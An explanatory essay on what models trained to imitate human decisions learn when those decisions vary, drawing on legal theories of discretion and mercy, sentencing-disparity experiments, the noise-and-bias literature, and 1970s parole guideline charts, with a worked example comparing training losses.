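# What imitation of human judgments captures when those judgments are noisy and discretionary

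## Discretion, mercy, noise and bias in a record of decisions

Courts, parole boards and lenders keep records of the judgments their staff make about other people, and so do companies that pay raters to compare chatbot answers. Imitation means training a computer model to reproduce such recorded decisions. Engineers supply past cases with the decision made in each, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs are close to those decisions. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write down what makes a decision good. Few people could write a complete rule for sentencing burglars, though experienced judges sentence them every week.

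Similar decisions in a record can have different causes. Suppose three judges each pass an unusually short prison sentence. One has thought hard about a defendant who is gravely ill, one is in a good mood after lunch, and one goes easy on young men who resemble his son. The record contains only the three sentences, and it is not obvious which of principled leniency, chance and prejudice a model trained on it will reproduce. Lawyers and philosophers distinguished these causes long before anyone trained a model.

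### Discretion

Discretion is the authority to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open, on grounds the decider can defend. The requirement of defensible grounds comes mostly from H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher who lectured on discretion at Harvard in November 1956. His text then stayed in two colleagues' files for more than half a century. *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* describes how Shaw found it there, and the Harvard Law Review published it as *Discretion* (2013).

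Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a clear rule, and Dajović recounts his examples in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*. A guest who takes a martini instead of a sherry because she prefers the taste makes a choice but exercises no discretion. Nor does someone who stands up for the national anthem, because a clear rule settles the matter. A young hostess does exercise discretion when she decides whether to lay her old silver knives at her first dinner party. The knives are beautiful, but also heavy, rather blunt and a little pretentious. She wants a handsome table and comfortable guests, no rule ranks one aim above the other, and she cannot know how the evening will go. She thinks through what might go wrong and perhaps asks an older cousin. People will call her decision wise or unwise more readily than right or wrong, but she must still be able to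 defend it by a principle that deserves rational approval, not by a hunch or a prejudice.

Hart argues that every legal system needs such decisions, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not settled what they want in the cases they did not imagine. Sometimes they openly leave the choice to a judge, as when a statute tells the judge to follow the best interests of the child. At other times, a rule that looked specific turns out to give no single answer.

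Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, complained that the word "discretion" covers several different situations. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out his three senses. A sergeant ordered to form a team of his most experienced soldiers has discretion in a weak sense, because he must use judgment to apply the standard he was given. A baseball umpire has discretion in another weak sense, because nobody can overturn his call. A sergeant told only to pick five men has strong discretion. Dworkin added that even this sergeant is open to criticism if he picks stupidly or out of spite.

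The distinction matters when learning from many deciders at once. If two sergeants name different men as the most experienced, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, and pooling the opinions of twenty sergeants should get closer to the truth. If the order was only to pick five men, two sergeants can differ with neither at fault, and there is no correct list for pooling to approximate. In sentencing, a judge who must weigh the seriousness of a burglary resembles a sergeant told to pick the most experienced men, while a judge choosing freely within a wide statutory range is more like one told to pick any five.

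### Equity and mercy

Some decisions depart from a rule to serve its purpose. Equity means correcting a general rule where it would give the wrong result in a particular case. The classic account is in Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that all law is universal but some matters have no correct universal statement, so lawmakers write for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes err. When it does, the equitable judge supplies what the legislator would have said had he been present. Aristotle compared such a decision to the lead ruler used by the builders of Lesbos, which bends to the shape of the stone.

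Mercy is treating someone less harshly than the rule or their desert allows, out of concern for that person. *On Mercy*, the last essay in *Seneca's Essays Volume I*, is the Stoic philosopher's advice to the emperor Nero, and it offers several definitions because Seneca did not trust any single one to be complete. One defines mercy as remitting part of a punishment that is deserved and due, but Seneca himself raised the objection that "no virtue gives to any man less than his due." He distinguished mercy from pity, which responds to a person's plight without considering its cause, and from pardon, by which a judge admits to leaving a duty undone. His merciful judge lets one offender off with a reprimand because he is young enough to reform, and frees another because wine led him astray. The judge believes in each case that this is the most just course open to him, which brings mercy very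 close to equity.

Philosophers still disagree about whether mercy differs from equity. Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, sees only a small difference. On her account, mercy attends to the features of an offender's life and circumstances that partly extenuate the fault, even when the offence meets the law's strict test of responsibility. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, sees a larger difference. He argues that equity corrects the estimate of what someone deserves, whereas mercy means accepting that estimate and punishing less anyway. He draws four grounds for mercy from legal practice. He thinks Nussbaum's account covers two of them, a brutal upbringing and an offence committed under unusual pressure, but leaves out sincere repentance and grave misfortune that the sentence would cruelly make worse. His example of misfortune is a father who breaks a law requiring smoke detectors and then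 loses his whole family in a fire. The father still deserves the same punishment, but imposing all of it would be cruel.

An old argument opposes this view, and Tasioulas traces it to Anselm's puzzle about how God can be both just and merciful. Murphy (1986) applied it to judges in *Mercy and Legal Justice*. A judge who gives a lighter sentence because of an offender's circumstances is doing justice with proper care if those circumstances affect what the offender deserves, and is acting unjustly if they don't. On this argument, mercy has no role in a criminal court. It is still possible in private dealings, where a creditor can let a poor debtor off without wronging anybody.

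Tasioulas replies that justice is only one of the values that bear on punishment. If punishment is meant to communicate condemnation to the wrongdoer, then forcing the bereaved father to attend to a wrong that already consumes him adds suffering for no purpose. Duff, in *The Intrusion of Mercy*, holds a similar theory of punishment but places mercy outside the law, where a merciful judge goes beyond her legal role for moral reasons that conflict with penal justice. He thinks she will rarely need to do so in a decent system, and he rejects repentance as a ground for mercy. Murphy's dilemma seems strongest when "justice" is stretched to include every morally relevant fact, and Tasioulas is right that this settles the matter by definition. The dilemma still matters in practice, because if judges cannot agree on whether a dying parent reduces what a burglar deserves, a model cannot learn the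 answer from the length of the sentences they impose.

A second dispute is about consistency. The philosopher Ross Harrison objected that mercy means treating like cases differently, which a state may not do. Tasioulas answers that a merciful judge acts on grounds that can recur in other cases. He leaves open whether those grounds oblige a judge to be lenient or merely permit it. If they only permit it, two conscientious judges can treat the same defendant differently and both act properly. Duff goes further and argues that when a judge has good reason to spare one of two equally guilty offenders, the other has no complaint merely because she did not spare him too. On these views, some of the inconsistency in a court's record comes from the proper use of mercy.

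### Noise and bias

Researchers who study judgment start from the opposite presumption. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) give the example of two judges in one courthouse who sentence people differently for the same crime, and they distinguish three sources of noise.

Level noise is a difference in overall severity between judges. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* gives the example of two judges who sentence the same ten defendants, with one averaging a year more than the other. That extra year is level noise. Pattern noise is a difference in which cases each judge treats severely. Two judges with the same average may still differ in this way if one is harder on fraud and the other on violence. Occasion noise is variation in the same judge's decisions from one moment to another. strategy+business' *How noisy is your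 company* gives a medical example, a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

Bias is an error or prejudice that pushes judgments in the same direction on average. Econlib's review of the book uses the example of a lender to distinguish bias from noise. A lender that turns down too many applicants is biased towards refusal, but one that approves the right proportion can still be noisy, accepting some bad applicants and refusing some good ones. Disparity means different outcomes in similar cases, whatever the cause.

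Where a correct answer exists, the average squared error of many judgments of one case equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, with noise measured as the standard deviation of the judgments. Averaging many independent judgments reduces the noise but not the bias. If every judge in a district adds three months for defendants from one neighbourhood, the average sentence for those defendants includes the full three months, and any model that predicts this average well will include them too.

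The word "unwanted" makes the definition of noise hard to apply. Suppose four judges in ten spare a certain kind of defendant and otherwise sentence exactly as their colleagues do. The resulting spread fits the description of pattern noise, but it also fits Tasioulas's description of a mercy that judges may show but need not. Because the statistics are identical, we can tell the two apart only with a view about what the judges had authority to do and why they did it.

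### What a record leaves out

A typical record holds the outcome of each case and some facts about it, such as the charge and the defendant's age and previous convictions, but seldom the reasons for the outcome. Tasioulas lists some of the motives officials have had for being lenient in the name of mercy, including bribes, fear of the powerful, crowded prisons and the promise of evidence against accomplices. Leniency for any of these reasons would appear in a dataset as a low number, just as leniency out of compassion would.

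Even recorded reasons can mislead. Tasioulas argues that courts uneasy about mercy tend to stretch the categories they are comfortable with, recording a plea for compassion as reduced responsibility or an excuse. Mercy may also be granted after sentencing. In the English case of Duffy, a woman killed her violent husband after he had gone to bed. The jury convicted her of murder but recommended mercy, her death sentence was commuted to life imprisonment, and she was free in less than three years. A dataset of sentences passed at trial would show only a murder conviction and a death sentence.

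The data used to train chatbots have the same gap. Companies ask annotators, who may be people or programs, which of two answers from a language model is better, and then train the model on their choices. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares these annotators with judges, since both have to apply broad principles that conflict. In the paper's example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One annotator may care most about medical accuracy, another about sending the user to a doctor, and a third about not frightening the user, so their choices differ. The record shows only which answer each annotator chose, and as Buyl and colleagues point out, that choice doesn't capture the annotator's reasons or show how they balanced one principle against another.

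One response is to aim at the reasons directly through value learning, which means training a model to find and act on what people care about, using their decisions as evidence. An imitator of a court only has to predict the sentence, while a value learner would have to work out the sentence's purpose and apply it to a defendant unlike any in the record. This is harder to do from the same evidence, which may fit several purposes equally well.

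### What each training target recovers

What an imitator learns depends partly on how its makers score its mistakes. The scoring rule, or training target, is a formula that penalizes the model according to the distance between its output and the recorded decision, and training searches for the output with the lowest average penalty. When people disagree about identical cases, no single output can match all their decisions, so the formula determines which compromise the model learns. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the results are as follows.

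Minimizing squared error recovers the mean. The penalty is the square of the gap between the model's output, m, and the judge's recorded sentence, y, and the average of (y − m)² is smallest when m equals the average of y. Squaring penalizes large misses disproportionately, so even a few extreme sentences pull the output towards them.

Minimizing absolute error gives the median sentence. The penalty is the size of the gap between the output and each sentence, unsquared. Raising the output by a day brings it a day closer to every longer sentence and a day further from every shorter one, so the total penalty stops falling once half the sentences lie on each side. The result doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying sentences are.

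Log loss recovers the whole distribution of judges' sentences. The model assigns a probability to each possible sentence, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one the judge passed, so a confident wrong answer is penalized heavily. If 40% of judges choose some outcome, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives that outcome a probability of 40%. Language models learn to predict text under this rule, which engineers call cross-entropy, and the models that score chatbot answers usually learn from annotators' choices in the same way.

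Somebody has to choose how to turn a distribution into a decision. Taking the most likely output gives the mode, which is the most common decision. Sampling, or drawing an output at random according to the probabilities, reproduces the full range of human decisions in the proportions in which people made them.

### The carer

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. In one court, the usual sentence for a certain offence is 24 months. One defendant in ten is the sole carer for a dying parent. 40% of judges give such a defendant 6 months, and the other 60% give the usual 24. The cases are otherwise identical. Out of 1,000 defendants, 100 are carers, and 40 of those get 6 months.

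Suppose first that the data record which defendants are carers. A model trained to minimize squared error gives every carer the mean, 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 24 = 16.8 months, a sentence no judge gave. This treats all carers equally and leaves the total time they serve unchanged. But the lenient judges presumably chose 6 months so that the defendant could be home before the parent died, and a defendant released after 16.8 months may well be too late.

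Trained on absolute error, the same model gives every carer 24 months, because more than half the judges said 24. Picking the most likely output also gives 24, so neither method preserves the lenient judges' mercy. Like the law as Aristotle described it, the model follows what holds for the most part, but no equitable judge corrects the result. The result can also change abruptly. If the lenient share of judges rose from 40% to 60%, both methods would switch to 6 months for every carer, and the output would no longer reflect the stricter judges' decisions.

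A model trained with log loss reflects both groups of judges, giving a carer a 40% chance of 6 months and a 60% chance of 24. If sentences are sampled from those probabilities, chance decides which carers receive mercy. Chance also affected defendants in the original court, since their sentence depended on which judge they drew, but a judge who gave 6 months could explain why. There is no such explanation for a random draw, which may give one carer 6 months and the next 24 when nothing distinguishes their cases.

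The 40% figure could also describe two different courts. In one, four judges in ten always spare carers, on principle. In the other, every judge wavers and spares carers on four days out of ten. The two courts produce the same data unless the record includes the judge's name, in which case a steady principle shows up as a steady difference between judges.

Now suppose that nobody recorded which defendants were caring for a dying parent. Lawyers told the judges in court, but the clerk entered only the charge and the sentence. The model therefore receives the same input for all 1,000 defendants. The table shows both situations.

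| How the model produces a sentence | A carer, when the data include caring | Any defendant, when the data omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (mean) | 16.8 months | 23.28 months |
| Absolute error (median) | 24 months | 24 months |
| Likeliest output (mode) | 24 months | 24 months |
| Log loss, then sampling | 6 months with 40% probability, otherwise 24 | 6 months with 4% probability, otherwise 24 |

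Under squared error, everyone gets 23.28 months. The mercy shown to 40 people becomes a reduction of about three weeks for all 1,000, most of whom had no claim to it. Sampling does worse in one respect, because it picks who receives mercy at random. About 40 defendants in 1,000 still get 6 months, as they did in court, but on average 36 of them are caring for nobody. An auditor who compared only the spread of sentences would find that it matched that of the human judges.

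Real records usually fall between these extremes, because other recorded facts correlate with the missing one. Suppose the data omit caring but include age and sex, and half the women over fifty are carers. A model trained to minimise squared error then predicts 20.4 months for every woman over fifty, carer or not, and close to the full 24 for a thirty-year-old man nursing his father. The model has learned a real pattern in the judges' behaviour, but it predicts leniency for some people who aren't carers and little or none for some who are.

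Even when the data show that the defendant was caring for a parent, the reason for the 6 months remains unclear. One judge may have been thinking of the parent, who would otherwise die without help, and another of the defendant, who would otherwise lose the last months with a mother or father. Duff's kind of mercy rests on concern for the offender, and he notes that many writers would not call leniency for somebody else's sake mercy. Both judges give a sole carer the same sentence. They would sentence differently if the defendant had a sister who could take over the nursing, because the parent would no longer need this particular child but the defendant would still lose those last months. If the record contains only sole carers, no training target can recover which of the two judges the model ought to follow.

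A close match between the sentences a model recommends and those a court imposed is, by itself, little evidence of how the model handled the court's leniency. The model may have learned the reasons for it, averaged it away, or learned something else that happened to accompany it. The same possibilities arise with any record of human judgments, whether from a parole board or from people rating chatbot answers.

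## How much judges differ when they sentence the same case

Marvin Frankel had been a federal judge in New York for seven years when he published *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), which attacked the freedom he and his colleagues had in sentencing. Statutes set a maximum sentence for each crime, but judges had almost no guidance below that maximum. In a passage that Time quoted, Frankel called these powers "terrifying and intolerable" for a society that professes the rule of law. He complained that most convicted defendants could not predict whether they would get probation or years in prison. Frankel later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the book was influential because it sharply restated what lawyers and judges had known all along.

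The book's evidence was mostly anecdotal, as Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) pointed out in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. Ordinary court statistics could not show how much judges differ either, because two judges who pass different sentences have usually dealt with different defendants. Researchers needed many judges to sentence the same defendant.

### Fifty judges and twenty files

Frankel chaired the group of judges and lawyers that planned the first large experiment of this kind. It took place in the Second Circuit, which covers the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. All 43 active trial judges took part, along with seven semi-retired ones. Each week for six weeks, they received five presentence reports, which are probation officers' accounts of the crime and the offender that a judge reads before passing sentence (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit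 Sentencing Study*). The first twenty reports came from real cases, with names and dates altered. The probation offices had looked for cases that judges would not find unusual.

The table gives the range of sentences in four of the twenty cases.

| Type of crime | Harshest sentence | Median sentence | Lightest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
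| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison and a $5,000 fine | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years in prison | 3 years in prison | 4 years' probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

These ranges reflect broad disagreement rather than a few eccentric judges. In the bank robbery case, at least six judges chose 15 years or more and at least six chose 5 years. The judges disagreed in 16 of the 20 cases about whether the defendant should go to prison at all, and they still disagreed in 12 after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the most extreme sentences at both ends. The parole board could later shorten a long prison term, but it could do nothing about the difference between prison and probation.

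Partridge and Eldridge found no simple explanation for the disagreement. Judges with long experience disagreed with each other as much as recent appointees did. Differences between districts were small compared with differences between judges in the same district. Judges in the Eastern District of New York had for years discussed each sentence with two colleagues before passing it, and every judge had taken part in these meetings for at least two years. When they sentenced the experimental files alone, their sentences still differed widely.

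Few judges were consistently harsh or consistently lenient. For the 13 cases with the most complete responses, Partridge and Eldridge ranked the 50 judges from most to least severe. A judge who was always in the middle would have an average rank of 25.5, and 29 of the 50 had an average within three places of that. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest judges in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. One judge with an average rank of 27 gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the lightest in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient, so removing those three would have made little difference to the disagreement.

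The obvious weakness of the experiment is that the sentences were hypothetical. A few judges gave unlawful sentences, which suggests they took less care than they would have in court. To check whether this affected the results, Partridge and Eldridge looked only at judges with more than five years' experience and at offences that came up regularly in every district except the small district of Vermont, since familiarity should make up for taking less care. The disagreement was about as wide as before.

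*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) answers the objection better. It used a Polish examination in which 232 candidates for judicial posts each sentenced the same defendant. The candidates had six and a half hours and a court file of more than 100 pages. They had to justify the sentence at length, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The candidates were less experienced than Frankel's colleagues, but inattention is very unlikely to explain why their sentences differed.

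### Splitting the variance

Clancy and colleagues ran the first national experiment. In autumn 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal judges and asked them to sentence 16 invented offenders. Each case consisted of seven facts on a card, including the crime, the offender's age and his criminal record. Half the cases were bank robberies and half were frauds. The other facts also took one of two values. For example, an offender had either no previous arrests or a dozen arrests and four convictions. The researchers balanced the combinations so that they could estimate the effect of each fact separately.

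The average sentence was seven years. Kahneman (2021) reports in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'* that two randomly chosen judges sentencing the same offender differed by more than three and a half years on average. The judges were unanimous about imposing prison in only three of the 16 cases, according to UChicago News.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein reanalysed these data in *Noise*, and their division into level and pattern noise closely matches a table in the original paper. Clancy and colleagues divided the variance in prison terms given by the 208 judges in their analysis into three parts. Differences between the cases accounted for 45%. This variation is desirable, since an armed robber with a long record should not receive the same sentence as a first-time fraudster. Another 21% came from differences in the judges' average severity, or level noise. The remaining 34% came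 from interactions between judges and cases, or pattern noise.

The sums of squares in the same table can be converted into years. The sum for the judges' average severity is 23,916. Dividing it by the 3,328 sentences (208 judges times 16 cases) gives a variance of 7.2, or a standard deviation of about 2.7 years. The same calculation for the interactions, whose sum of squares is 37,985, gives about 3.4 years. Variances add, so the total noise has a standard deviation of the square root of 2.7² + 3.4², or about 4.3 years, around an average sentence of seven years.

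Pattern noise is therefore the larger part here, which agrees with the shifting ranks in the Second Circuit. It also fits the conclusion of *Noise*, quoted by Econlib, that noise comes mostly from how particular judges react to particular cases. However, each judge sentenced each case only once, so the 34% also includes any occasion noise, for example if a judge was harsh on one card because the interview had dragged on.

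### Whether pattern noise is noise

A judge might always give young offenders shorter sentences than her colleagues do because she believes that people of 20 often grow out of crime and that prison makes this less likely. Another judge on the same court might believe that a young man needs a sharp early punishment to turn his life around. Both can defend their sentences in open court, and neither is deciding at random, but researchers who break down the variance in sentences would classify their disagreement as pattern noise.

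The 1981 data allow a rough test of how much pattern noise is steady in this way. Each fact took one of two contrasting values in each case, so a judge with a settled view about fraud, for example, would show it across all 16 cards. Clancy and colleagues found that steady reactions explained 22.8 of the 34 percentage points. Judges differed most over the type of crime (11.7 points), then over the offender's record (4.8) and the amount of money (2.3). Age accounted for only 1.5.

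Some of this would appear by chance. Sixteen cases can be compared in 15 independent ways, and the paper lists six of them. The other nine share the remaining 11 points or so. That is about 1.2 each, which is roughly what an arbitrary comparison would produce. The figure for type of crime is nearly ten times that, so the judges did hold different views about how fraud compares with robbery. On average they gave offenders aged 18 to 24 about 14 months less than those over 35, but the figure for age is barely above 1.2. Judges may disagree on principle about whether to spare the young, but this study is not good evidence that they do.

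The judges' own explanations suggest that their disagreements came from principle. Interviewers asked them to name the main purpose of their sentence in four of the cases. For one fraud by an older man with no record, 38% said rehabilitation, 30% said deterring other people and 26% said deterring the offender himself. In many of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave the longest terms and judges who wanted to rehabilitate him gave the shortest. Clancy and colleagues concluded that judges were already following "self-made guidelines", which differed from one judge to the next. They also warned that the judges named their purposes after choosing the sentence, so some may have named a purpose to justify it.

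Even level noise partly reflects judges' beliefs. Among 116 judges who answered further questions, attitudes and region explained about 40% of the variance in average prison terms. Judges who thought it important to incapacitate criminals were harsher, and so were conservatives. Judges in the South were also harsher, though it is harder to see how a courthouse's location could justify a longer sentence for the same federal crime.

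Partridge and Eldridge had reached a similar view seven years earlier. They wrote that their data were consistent with every judge having a rational explanation for all 13 sentences, although the judges would have needed several different explanations between them. They could not find groups of judges who were severe in the same cases and lenient in the same cases, a pattern one would expect if the judges had split into two or three schools of thought. The data don't show whether each judge had a personal sentencing philosophy or whether many of the sentences were not based on any philosophy.

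A stable pattern in a judge's sentences rules out chance, but it does not show that the judge has a good reason for it. A judge who always added six months for Black defendants would also produce a stable pattern, and the 1981 cards could not have revealed it because they did not mention race. The National Academies' *Research on Sentencing* uses the term discrimination when judges rely on an objectionable factor such as race. Disparity can also arise without discrimination when judges give different weights to legitimate factors, as the two judges who disagree about young offenders do.

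Much of what *Noise* counts as pattern noise probably reflects sincere disagreement about what punishment is for, and calling it error assumes that the disagreement has a right answer. The variation in sentences is still unfair to defendants, who did nothing to deserve a judge with one view rather than another. As in the example of the carer, a model trained to predict the average sentence would learn a compromise that might serve neither judge's aim.

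### What other kinds of evidence can show

Different judges seldom sentence the same case outside an experiment, so most researchers rely on random assignment. If a court assigns cases randomly, judges have similar caseloads in the long run, and any lasting difference in their average severity must come from the judges. Economists have used this method to compare disparity before and after the federal sentencing reforms of the 1980s, and to study differences among bail magistrates.

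Studies that use random assignment measure level noise well but pattern noise badly. Two judges who each imprison 40% of defendants look identical in the data, even if they would disagree about whom to imprison. The *Leniency Designs* (2025) manual notes that these studies typically lack a second decision on the same case, so researchers have to test for such disagreement indirectly. If two equally lenient judges would make the same choices, the people they sentence should have the same average outcomes, such as reoffending rates. A clear difference in those outcomes suggests that the judges would choose differently.

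Courts that sit in panels give more direct evidence. Henrik Sigstad examined over 2,900 cases in which several judges voted on the same defendant, in courts that included the US Supreme Court and appeal courts in Norway and São Paulo. In up to half of the disagreements, the judge who was usually more lenient took the harsher side (BI Norwegian Business School, *Are strict judges always strict?*, 2026). Appeals also provide evidence, because a second judge reviews a case that a first judge has decided. Norris used Canadian refugee appeals to estimate that judges who approve the same share of claimants would still disagree on 13% of them (*Judicial Errors*, 2017).

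None of these methods separates a judge's steady views from occasion noise. That would require the same judge to decide the same case more than once. Neither of the American experiments repeated a case, perhaps partly because a judge who recognizes a file may repeat the earlier answer.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe a human judge as responding to recorded facts, to relevant facts that nobody recorded, such as a defendant's remorse, and to noise, such as fatigue. Someone with only the recorded facts cannot tell the other two influences apart. The unexplained variation is usually large, and the National Academies' panel found that statistical studies of sentencing left two-thirds or more of the variance unexplained. That share does not measure noise alone, because it also includes the effects of facts that judges saw but nobody recorded. Experiments with identical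 files are valuable because they remove those effects.

In real cases, judges' reasons can help separate fact from noise in the remainder, provided somebody checks them. If a judge says she reduced a sentence because of the defendant's remorse, a researcher can check whether she does the same for other remorseful defendants. The line between fact and noise will sometimes remain unclear. For example, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class remorse as relevant information and demeanour as noise, yet a judge often has little besides demeanour to infer remorse from.

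### Meals, dice and birthdays

Some influences on a sentence are hard to justify on any principle. The best-known example comes from Israel, where Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso studied 1,112 requests for early release from prison. Eight judges heard the requests over 50 days, spending about six minutes on each. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, but the rate fell almost to zero before a meal break and returned to 65% afterwards. Danziger and colleagues attributed this to fatigue, since refusing a request preserves the status quo and is easier to justify.

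Chatziathanasiou (2022) found in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that people who favour using AI in courts often cite this study, and he argues that they should stop. His main reason is an objection by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who interviewed court staff and learned that the order of cases was not random. The judges tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who tend to lose, usually came last. Lawyers with several clients may also have presented their strongest cases first. Danziger and colleagues replied that their result held when they accounted for legal representation, but they did not say how much smaller the effect became.

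The psychologist Andreas Glöckner raised a second objection by simulating a judge who never gets tired. The simulated judge takes longer to grant a request than to refuse one, and stops for a break when the next case would not fit into the hour. The share of requests granted still falls steeply towards the end of the session, because only short cases fit into the last few minutes and most short cases are refusals. Another psychologist, Daniel Lakens, thought the reported effect was too large to be true, and wrote that if hunger affected people this much, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45.

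The objections do not prove that hunger has no effect on judges, but they leave little reason to believe the effect is this large. A model trained to imitate the judges, if it knew each case's place in the queue, would learn to refuse the late ones whether the judges were hungry or the late prisoners had no lawyers. But if the lack of lawyers were the real explanation, the model's predictions would go wrong as soon as the court changed its timetable.

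Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack avoided the problem of case order with an experiment published in 2006. They were studying anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. German legal professionals read about a shoplifter, rolled a pair of dice loaded to give either 3 or 9, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled a 9 chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a 3.

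The dice were assigned at random, so differences between cases cannot explain the result. The weakness is one that Uhl sees in all short hypothetical cases and calls "cheap talk", meaning that someone with nothing at stake may use whatever number is available. Real judges also hear numbers, such as the sentence a prosecutor asks for. Averaging over thousands of cases would largely remove the effect of random dice rolls, but it would not remove the bias if prosecutors always asked for too much.

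Daniel Chen and Arnaud Philippe studied several million decisions by French and American courts and found that judges were more lenient on a defendant's birthday. In France the sentences were a few percent shorter. Judges were not more lenient the day before or after, so it is unlikely that birthday defendants had committed milder crimes.

A defendant's birthday is a poor reason for a shorter sentence, even though a judge who notices the date on the file may well act out of mercy, feeling that it is cruel to send someone to prison on his birthday. Unlike a roll of the dice, the birthday is a fact about the defendant, but it has no bearing on what he did or how he will cope with his punishment, as youth or a dying parent might. The court's calendar decides whose hearing falls on a birthday. If the cruelty lies in being sentenced that day, the judge could wait until the next. Few judges would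 be willing to give the birthday as their reason in open court, and it would fail Hart's test of a defensible ground.

Judges may therefore be acting out of real kindness, but which defendants receive it is a matter of chance. The average also doesn't show how many judges feel this kindness. A 3% reduction could mean that every judge takes off a little, or that three judges in 50 cut the sentence in half and the rest change nothing. A model given the defendant's date of birth and the hearing date could learn the 3% reduction in either case, and would then apply it to every defendant sentenced on their birthday as reliably as it applied a reduction for pleading guilty.

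## Parole and sentencing guidelines fitted to past decisions in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, researchers built a statistical model of how the US Board of Parole had been deciding cases, and the board adopted the model as its policy. The board decided when federal prisoners could leave prison early, and critics had complained for years that it followed no clear policy. Its members said they judged each case on its merits, but the chairman, Maurice Sigler, conceded in 1973 that parole boards did not know how much weight they gave to each fact in a prisoner's file.

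Courts in Denver, Chicago, Newark and Philadelphia soon tried the same method on criminal sentences. The researchers used regression equations and printed charts. They hoped that copying a group's average decision would keep the group's experience and remove its inconsistency, and that hope still makes imitation attractive.

### How a parole board turned its averages into policy

Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins led the parole study with Peter Hoffman of the board's research staff. *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making* (Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues, 1974) describes how the researchers asked board members to rate each prisoner on a few scales when deciding the case. Two of the ratings, for the severity of the crime and for the prisoner's chances of staying out of trouble, predicted fairly accurately how long the board would make him wait for his next review. On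 the researchers' chart of this relationship, a first-time armed robber, whose crime was serious but whose prospects were good, could expect to wait 20 months, while someone with a minor crime and poor prospects could expect to wait 14.

Such ratings are matters of opinion, so for everyday use the researchers replaced them with facts from the file. They measured risk by giving a prisoner one point for each of eleven favourable facts, such as planning to live with his wife or children, or not having stolen a car as part of his crime. They sorted crimes into six levels of severity by the median time that people convicted of them had served. Even the severity levels in the first chart therefore reflected the board's past decisions, although board members later ranked the crimes themselves.

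The researchers then used about two years of decisions to find the median time served for each combination of severity and risk. They smoothed out irregularities by eye and put a range around each median. Under the chart for adults, a man convicted of armed robbery would serve 26 to 36 months if he was in the best of four risk groups, and 55 to 65 months if he was in the worst.

The researchers had suggested that board members rank the crimes and decide for themselves how long each kind of prisoner should serve. Members were reluctant to do this until they knew the method better, and they asked for a chart of recent practice instead.

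The board began using the chart in October 1972, in five prisons in the Northeast that accounted for about a fifth of its workload. Hearing examiners looked up the range for each prisoner and had to explain any recommendation outside it. In the first four months, 63% of their recommendations fell within the range. Wilkins, Kress and colleagues (1978), in *Sentencing Guidelines*, put the later figure at 80 to 85%. The National Academies panel counted at least nine other jurisdictions that had set up parole guidelines by the early 1980s.

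Every six months, the researchers would compare the chart with the latest decisions. If the median for a group had risen from 29 months to 31, the range would rise too, provided the board agreed. But by then the examiners' decisions would partly reflect the chart itself, so the comparison could not show whether the original medians had been sensible.

In discussing what such a chart could achieve, Wilkins distinguished "fairness", by which he meant treating similar people alike, from "justice", by which he meant agreement with an outside standard such as the law. A researcher can check fairness by comparing prisoners with one another, but that comparison cannot show whether 26 months is the right time for an armed robber to serve. A board could apply its chart with perfect fairness and still keep everyone in prison too long.

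In some of the parole project's exercises, participants chose which information to look at before deciding a case. Gottfredson and colleagues found that different people often reached the same decision from entirely different information. A formula that predicts such decisions well may therefore not describe how any of these people think.

### Building a chart for sentences

In July 1974, Wilkins, Gottfredson and Jack Kress began testing whether the method would work for sentencing. Working with judges in Denver and Vermont, they tried to record 205 facts about each of 200 cases per place. Nearly a quarter of these facts were missing from more than a quarter of the files. Many of the missing facts were about the offender's schooling and work, and the judges on the project's committee realized that they had often sentenced people without information they thought they were using.

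The researchers chose the facts for their equations by stepwise regression, which first selects the fact that best predicts the sentence, then the one that best predicts the remaining variation, and so on. In Denver, 14 facts explained 53% of the variance in sentences, and six of them accounted for nearly all of that. In Vermont, 13 facts explained 27%. The equivalent figure for parole was about 65%. The researchers had expected sentences to be harder to predict, because judges see a wider range of cases than parole boards do and must choose between prison and probation as well as set the length of prison terms.

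Their demonstration chart for Denver combined a score for the crime with a score for the offender. For example, a burglar with a crime score of 7 out of 12 might have one earlier conviction, for a felony that was not against a person (3 points), and have spent more than 30 days in jail for it (6 points). His offender score would be 9, and the chart would recommend prison with a maximum term of six to eight years. If he had also held a full-time job for over a year, his offender score would fall by 7 points to 2, and the chart would recommend no prison. Judges could still impose any lawful sentence, but the researchers wanted them to give written reasons for sentences outside the recommended range.

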